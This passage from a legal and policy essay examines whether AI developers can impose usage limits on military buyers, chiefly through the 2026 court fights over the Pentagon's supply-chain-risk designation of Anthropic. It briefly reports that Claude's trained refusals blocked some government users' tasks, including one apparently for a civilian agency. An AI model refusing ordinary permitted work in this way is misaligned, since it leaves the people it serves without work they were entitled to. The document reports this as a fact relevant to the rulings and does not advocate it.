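Buyers accepted all three limits that states set, but only two of the five that companies wanted. This fits the view that people see a government's limits as more legitimate, but the governments were also in a stronger position. Ukraine depended on the United States for much more than missiles. Cook recalls that in early 2025 Washington cut off Ukraine's access to American intelligence to push it towards peace talks. The F-35 and Starlink show that a company can also get a buyer to accept its limits if the buyer depends on it enough.

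Clear terms before delivery seem to affect how the parties argue more than whether the buyer accepts the limits. Microsoft's terms were published, and Unit 8200 apparently ignored them. Ukraine complained especially that the speed cap came without warning, and Arkansas and McKesson fought over what the state had promised when it bought the drug. The Pentagon had knowingly signed the F-35 contract, which is probably why it complained about the contract but did not accuse Lockheed Martin of seizing power.

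A seller's power to enforce a limit does more to explain whether the limit works than whether the buyer accepts it. SpaceX could slow a drone within seconds, whereas a drug company might learn from a newspaper that a prison had its product. Microsoft could also act quickly, but only after journalists told it what to look for, and by then the buyer had left. Ukraine agreed to American inventories even though enforcement was weak.

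In all eight cases, buyers tolerated limits on products they could not get elsewhere and rejected limits when another supplier or method was available. The Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's two limits also fits this pattern, since OpenAI was ready to supply a model on other terms. The pattern is somewhat circular, because escaping a limit itself shows that the buyer had an alternative. Missouri is better evidence, since everyone knew in advance that hospitals needed European propofol. Ukraine is also better evidence, since it asked permission to fire American missiles into Russia but attacked refineries there with its own drones. Trump had to apply pressure to stop those attacks, and Ukraine resumed them on 15 October 2026 after a short pause.

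On this explanation, lethality matters only indirectly. A very deadly weapon may be hard to replace because few countries can make it, and a buyer with few alternatives will accept more limits. The buyer's weak bargaining position explains why it accepts the limits but does not show that they are just. Ukraine accepted a speed cap because it had no other satellites, and that does not make the cap legitimate.

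Eight cases are too few to separate these explanations with much confidence, especially since four involve the war in Ukraine and two involve Israel. The cases also usually became known because someone complained. Limits that buyers accept quietly rarely make the news, so the table probably exaggerates how often buyers reject them. Most military contracts are at least partly secret, and some may limit how weapons are used without any outsider knowing. The table includes Nimbus only because someone leaked the Finance Ministry's documents.

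## What procurement law and the courts allow

In the United States, a company may offer the Pentagon software with usage limits, and the Pentagon may refuse to buy it on those terms. This is true however lethal the product is. The two cases Anthropic brought in March 2026 were mainly about how far the government may go against a company that won't drop its limits.

### Whose terms apply

Federal rules require agencies to buy commercial software under the licence the seller customarily gives the public, unless that licence conflicts with federal law or doesn't meet the agency's needs. Software is commercial if it is of a type that ordinary customers use for non-government purposes. A company that sells a model to banks can therefore start from its own usage policy when it sells to the Pentagon.

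Federal law overrides some common licence terms. For example, an agency can't promise to pay a seller's unlimited future legal costs, because Congress hasn't appropriated the money. A standard clause in General Services Administration contracts also stops a seller from suspending an agency's access because it thinks the agency has broken the licence. But no general rule invalidates usage limits, so an agency that dislikes one has to say that the limit doesn't meet its needs. Hegseth in effect said this in advance for every AI contract in his January memo.

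The government has more rights to software if it paid for the development. Under the Pentagon's standard clauses for noncommercial software, it gets unlimited rights in anything developed entirely at its expense, including the right to use it for any purpose and pass it to others. If the company shared the cost, the government gets rights for government purposes, which normally become unlimited after five years. If the company paid for everything, the government gets much narrower rights. These clauses help explain why missile makers don't set usage limits, since the government usually pays for missile designs. But they would also rule out limits on a government-funded payroll program.

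A general-purpose model can be hard to fit into this scheme. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model and the Pentagon pays $2 million to adapt it to sonar recordings. The Pentagon might get wide rights in the adaptation, which is useless without the model. In August 2025 the Pentagon published a guide to help its contracting officers acquire intellectual property rights in AI systems. The dispute with Anthropic followed within five months, and Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* argues that it exposed a "conflicted strategy". The standard clauses didn't automatically apply to Anthropic's $200 million agreement, because it was an "other transaction".

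Lethality hardly appears in these rules. In 2006 Congress required the defence secretary to make a special determination before the Pentagon bought a major weapon system as a commercial product. But Congress was worried about overcharging, and the rules classed weapon systems as major by the size of their programme's budget. Danger matters more directly under a 1958 law that lets the Pentagon agree to cover a contractor's losses from "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks. That law protects the contractor from financial ruin but does not change its say over how the product is used.

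### Compelling a company to sell

In February Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which might let the Pentagon impose its terms without Anthropic's consent. The 1950 Act lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defence and to fill them before other orders. A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime. These powers don't depend on whether a product is lethal, and presidents used them to get ventilators in 2020 and baby formula in 2022.

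It is unclear whether the Defense Production Act could have removed Anthropic's limits. An ordinary order under the Act requires a company to deliver its usual product sooner, whereas Hegseth wanted Claude on different terms. The Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, as long as the supplier treats its customers alike. Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were regular terms. The government could have replied that the exception covers only matters such as price and payment, and that a seller can't use its own contract to escape a law designed to override sellers' preferences.

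Anthropic would have had more trouble arguing that Hegseth was ordering a product the company didn't make. Both limits existed only in the contract, so the Pentagon could have used the same model without them. Anthropic's argument would have been stronger if Hegseth had also demanded a model with no trained refusals, because the company would have had to train a new one. No court has ruled on this because the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the time it announced the designation, as Lawfare reported.

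### Who is liable when a product fails

A company that gives up control over how the armed forces use its product may still worry about being sued when something goes wrong. The Supreme Court gave military contractors a defence in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter had crashed into the sea off Virginia in 1983, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water.

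By five votes to four, the Court held that a contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers it knew about that the government didn't. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that designing military equipment involves trading safety against combat effectiveness, and that courts shouldn't use state law to second-guess the government's choice. The defence depends on who made the design decision, not on how deadly the equipment is, and the part at issue in this case was an escape hatch.

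The developer of a general-purpose model might not qualify for the protection that a missile maker has. Nobody at the Pentagon approved precise specifications for Claude's behaviour, and probably nobody could have written them. The Pentagon does test and approve each new version, but a court could decide that accepting a finished product is different from choosing its design. A developer that agrees to any lawful use may therefore give up control without getting that protection. This gives it a commercial reason to want limits, though a government promise to cover its losses would serve it equally well. The condition about warnings also gives every contractor a reason to disclose the dangers it knows about.

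Contractors may have more protection from lawsuits when their products kill people in combat. In 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. Some of the victims' families sued the United States and the makers of the ship's air-defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, reasoning that neither the armed forces nor their suppliers owe a duty of care to the people against whom force is directed in combat. Courts have since disagreed about how far this protection extends. Where it applies, a lethal use exposes the developer to less risk of a lawsuit than a nonlethal one. This gives developers less commercial reason to limit lethal uses, even though the moral case for limiting them is strongest.

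### Two laws on supply chain risk

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had excluded it under two statutes, and Congress sends challenges under the newer one straight to the D.C. Circuit. The older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, comes from a 2010 law, and the newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from a 2018 law. Their language is similar, with a few important differences.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
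|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What is protected | National security systems | Covered information technology |
| What the Pentagon must find | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available | The same |
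| Who must be told | Committees of Congress | The supplier, who may respond, though the Pentagon can delay this if the need is urgent |
| Result for Anthropic | Exclusion unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Exclusion lawful, 25 September 2026 |

Neither test mentions lethality. Section 3252 comes closest because it covers national security systems, which include equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. But they also include systems for intelligence and commanding forces, so a program that translates intercepted messages may qualify as readily as one that guides a missile.

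### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked three measures against Anthropic on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, Hegseth had forbidden military contractors to do any business with it, and the Pentagon had then made the formal designation under section 3252.

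Lin held that section 3252 is directed at covert acts and hacks. Congress was worried about attacks through a globalised technology industry, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". A company that openly states its terms is doing something quite different. Lin wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary just because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms", even if the Pentagon then trusts it less.

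The Pentagon had also skipped steps the law requires. Hegseth sent six identical letters to committees of Congress, in which he said less intrusive measures were unavailable but didn't discuss any. One obvious measure was to stop buying Claude, which Anthropic had offered to help with. The government replied that this would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, but Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules seem to cover subcontractors too. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating with Anthropic. He said reorganisations in 2025 had moved the job to his office, but he didn't claim that anyone had changed the regulation.

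Lin's broadest finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. A government may respond more freely to a contractor's speech when it acts as a customer than as a sovereign. The district court held that the measures against Anthropic were acts of a sovereign, because they reached agencies with no role in national security and private dealings unrelated to military work. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company.

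She relied partly on timing. Nobody had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei's statement. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Amodei also used the statement to refuse the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth had set a deadline for accepting those terms, and he and Trump acted on the day it expired. They would probably have acted that day even if Amodei had refused in a private letter.

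The breadth of the measures is better evidence. A customer that only wants different contract terms has no reason to stop the Federal Housing Finance Agency from using Claude, or to stop a shipbuilder from using it in its personnel office. Fear of sabotage does not easily explain the government's conduct either. Lin noted that Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential to national security. Lin also noted that the government was discussing work with Anthropic's new model, Mythos, within weeks of the designation.

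Finally, Lin found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by damaging its reputation and taking away its right to compete for federal work without first telling it the reasons or letting it respond. She cited a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which had required advance notice before the Pentagon labelled the company Hesai a "Chinese military company". Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars in total revenue for 2026. More than 100 business customers had contacted it about the measures.

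The ruling doesn't depend on lethality. Lin considered limits on government use of advanced AI a matter of great public concern, which strengthened Anthropic's claim to speak about them. But she treated surveillance and autonomous weapons alike. A company that argued publicly against using its software to track protesters would have the same protection.

The ruling also gives developers no right to have their limits accepted. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, and she did not order it to keep using Claude. Her reasoning would not have prevented Hegseth from simply letting the agreement end because he wanted a supplier with other terms. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

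### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court was more cautious about interfering. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The three judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. Their reasoning relied on the war and the court's proper role, so it would apply to translation software as well as to targeting software.

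In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that the statute covers. He relied on the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude to stop it from doing certain tasks, which had blocked government users more than once, and on a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation overseas.

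The statute's wording supports the majority in one respect. Congress wrote "an adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018, so the newer law can apply to an American company that wishes the country well. AFPI, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government, goes further with a legal version of the argument from dependence. It argues that military operations may be at risk if a vendor can withhold, change or attach terms to technology they depend on, even if the vendor means no harm.

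However, "any person" settles only who can pose a risk. It is harder to decide what that person must be likely to do, and whether a restriction the developer has openly disclosed can "manipulate" a product. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and the items here (sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data) all sound hostile, although people also use "manipulate" for any skilful handling of a thing. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats.

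The majority's facts also do not fully match the dispute. The refusals it cited came from restrictions built into Claude, whereas the two limits Anthropic refused to drop were purely contractual and could not block anything. The best answer to this objection is that a developer can train its views into the next version. At the May hearing, Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer that it hardly mattered whether the court looked at the current model or the one the Pentagon would need in three months, because AI would be totally different by then, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

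That answer applies to every developer that trains refusals into its models, and OpenAI also runs filters on its service. If built-in restrictions are enough to create a supply chain risk, the Pentagon could probably exclude any leading AI company and is choosing not to. The difference would then be whether officials trust the company, a reason Lin found insufficient under the older law. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

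On speech, the majority held that Anthropic was excluded for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting regulation of AI. On due process, it held that the Pentagon had done enough by promptly telling the company about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and then letting the company object. The Trade Associations (2026), four industry bodies including CCIA, had argued in a brief that the Pentagon followed neither the procedures in section 4713 nor the usual ones for barring a contractor.

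Lethality appears in the opinion only as background. Katsas described how Claude could identify a target and launch a strike without human involvement, and he called both the technology's power and its potential for misuse obvious. But he didn't argue that a deadlier product leaves its developer less control. At least one of the blocked tasks seems to have been for a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The majority was concerned with whether the software would do what officials asked, which matters for any software the Pentagon relies on.

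The majority comes nearest to Argument A when it explains who must weigh the risks of a new technology: "But in our Republic, it is the President and the Secretary of War" (quoted in Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). This is a version of premise A1, which Anthropic had always accepted. It explains why judges should defer to Hegseth about what the Pentagon buys, but it doesn't show that a company does wrong by offering limited terms, and the court didn't say so.

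Judge Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. Axios reported that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department" at the hearing. She presumably reads the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" as narrowing the statute much more than the majority did.

### What the rulings leave open

The two courts disagreed about why the government acted, although they considered many of the same events. Each seems to have the better argument about the measures it reviewed. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic from its own supply chain under section 4713, which the court attributed to the contract terms. Hegseth made his threat conditional on those terms, which supports the court's view. But a dispute over terms can't explain a ban on contractors' private dealings or an order to every civilian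 agency.

Both results can therefore stand. The government may not enforce the wider bans, but the Pentagon may refuse to buy from Anthropic and may stop its contractors from using the company as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. What counts as Pentagon work is uncertain. The law firm Wiley, in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, reports that government lawyers described the section 3252 designation narrowly, saying a contractor could still use Claude for its other customers and even, under a general licence, to write software for a Pentagon system. Those assurances did not cover section 4713.

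Further rulings may change this. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the petition was apparently still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, however, and full courts rarely rehear cases. In California, the government had already appealed against Lin's temporary order to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against her August ruling too.

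Even a final victory for Anthropic would leave much about usage limits undecided. Neither court held that a developer may bind the armed forces against their will, or that it may not propose limits and decline the contract if the Pentagon refuses them. It is also unclear whether the D.C. Circuit would allow the Pentagon to exclude a company whose limits appear only in its contract and whose model never refuses a request. The same question would arise for a missile maker whose contract bans certain targets. The Pentagon could call the maker unreliable, but it would struggle to show that the maker had manipulated the missile itself.

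A developer that refuses the Pentagon's terms could always lose its own contract. For now, under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, it may also lose its place as a supplier to every contractor on Pentagon projects. A small company that earns most of its revenue from such work could hardly take that risk, so in practice the freedom to set limits may belong mainly to companies that can afford to lose the military as a customer.

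### Rules that would replace the bargaining

The government has begun to write its preferred terms into general rules. Hegseth's memo did this for the military, and a clause that the General Services Administration drafted in March would do it for civilian agencies, allowing them to use AI systems for any lawful government purpose. The government usually buys commercial software under the seller's customary licence, but the clause would override that licence with the government's terms. It doesn't treat lethal uses differently and would give the National Park Service the same freedom as an agency that carries guns, so it can't be based on the idea that makers of deadly products should have less control over their use.

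Congress has treated the deadliest weapons as a special case in at least one law. The defence authorisation act for 2025 declared that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A 2023 bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, which Congress did not pass, would have gone further by forbidding the government to spend money on an autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Both measures restrict what the government may do with its weapons, but neither changes the makers' rights.

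For other autonomous weapons, Congress has mostly asked the Pentagon for reports. Congress could turn Directive 3000.09 into a statute, so that a defence secretary could not loosen the rules alone. If it kept the directive's definitions, the approval required would depend on whether a person or the weapon selects the target, so a drone that kills one person would need the same approval as one that kills fifty.

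A law on surveillance would set limits that don't depend on the use of force. In April 2024, for example, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying certain personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The bill, which the Senate did not pass, addressed much the same gap that Amodei later described.

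If Congress passed laws like these, an "any lawful use" clause would no longer permit the uses they banned, and a developer's own limits on those uses would add little beyond a claim for breach of contract. The bans would also apply whichever company supplied the model. At present, a limit that Anthropic negotiates does not stop the Pentagon from using a competitor's product for the same purpose.

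A large part of Tillipman's case for legislation is that procurement contracts were never designed to settle how a country uses AI in war. A contract is an agreement between two parties, often secret, and its terms reflect which of them needed the deal more. Schneier wants stronger procurement protections, which would matter even if Congress could not agree on which military uses to restrict. Congress could, for instance, add the words "an adversary" to the 2018 law, or state that openly disclosed contract terms are not a supply chain risk.

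Legislation has drawbacks. New models appear every few months, while a bill can take years, and a definition that fits today's drones may fit the next ones badly. Congress could also forbid AI sellers from limiting any lawful government use. That would give the Pentagon's position the democratic backing that a memo lacks, and developers who objected would have to stop selling to the government.
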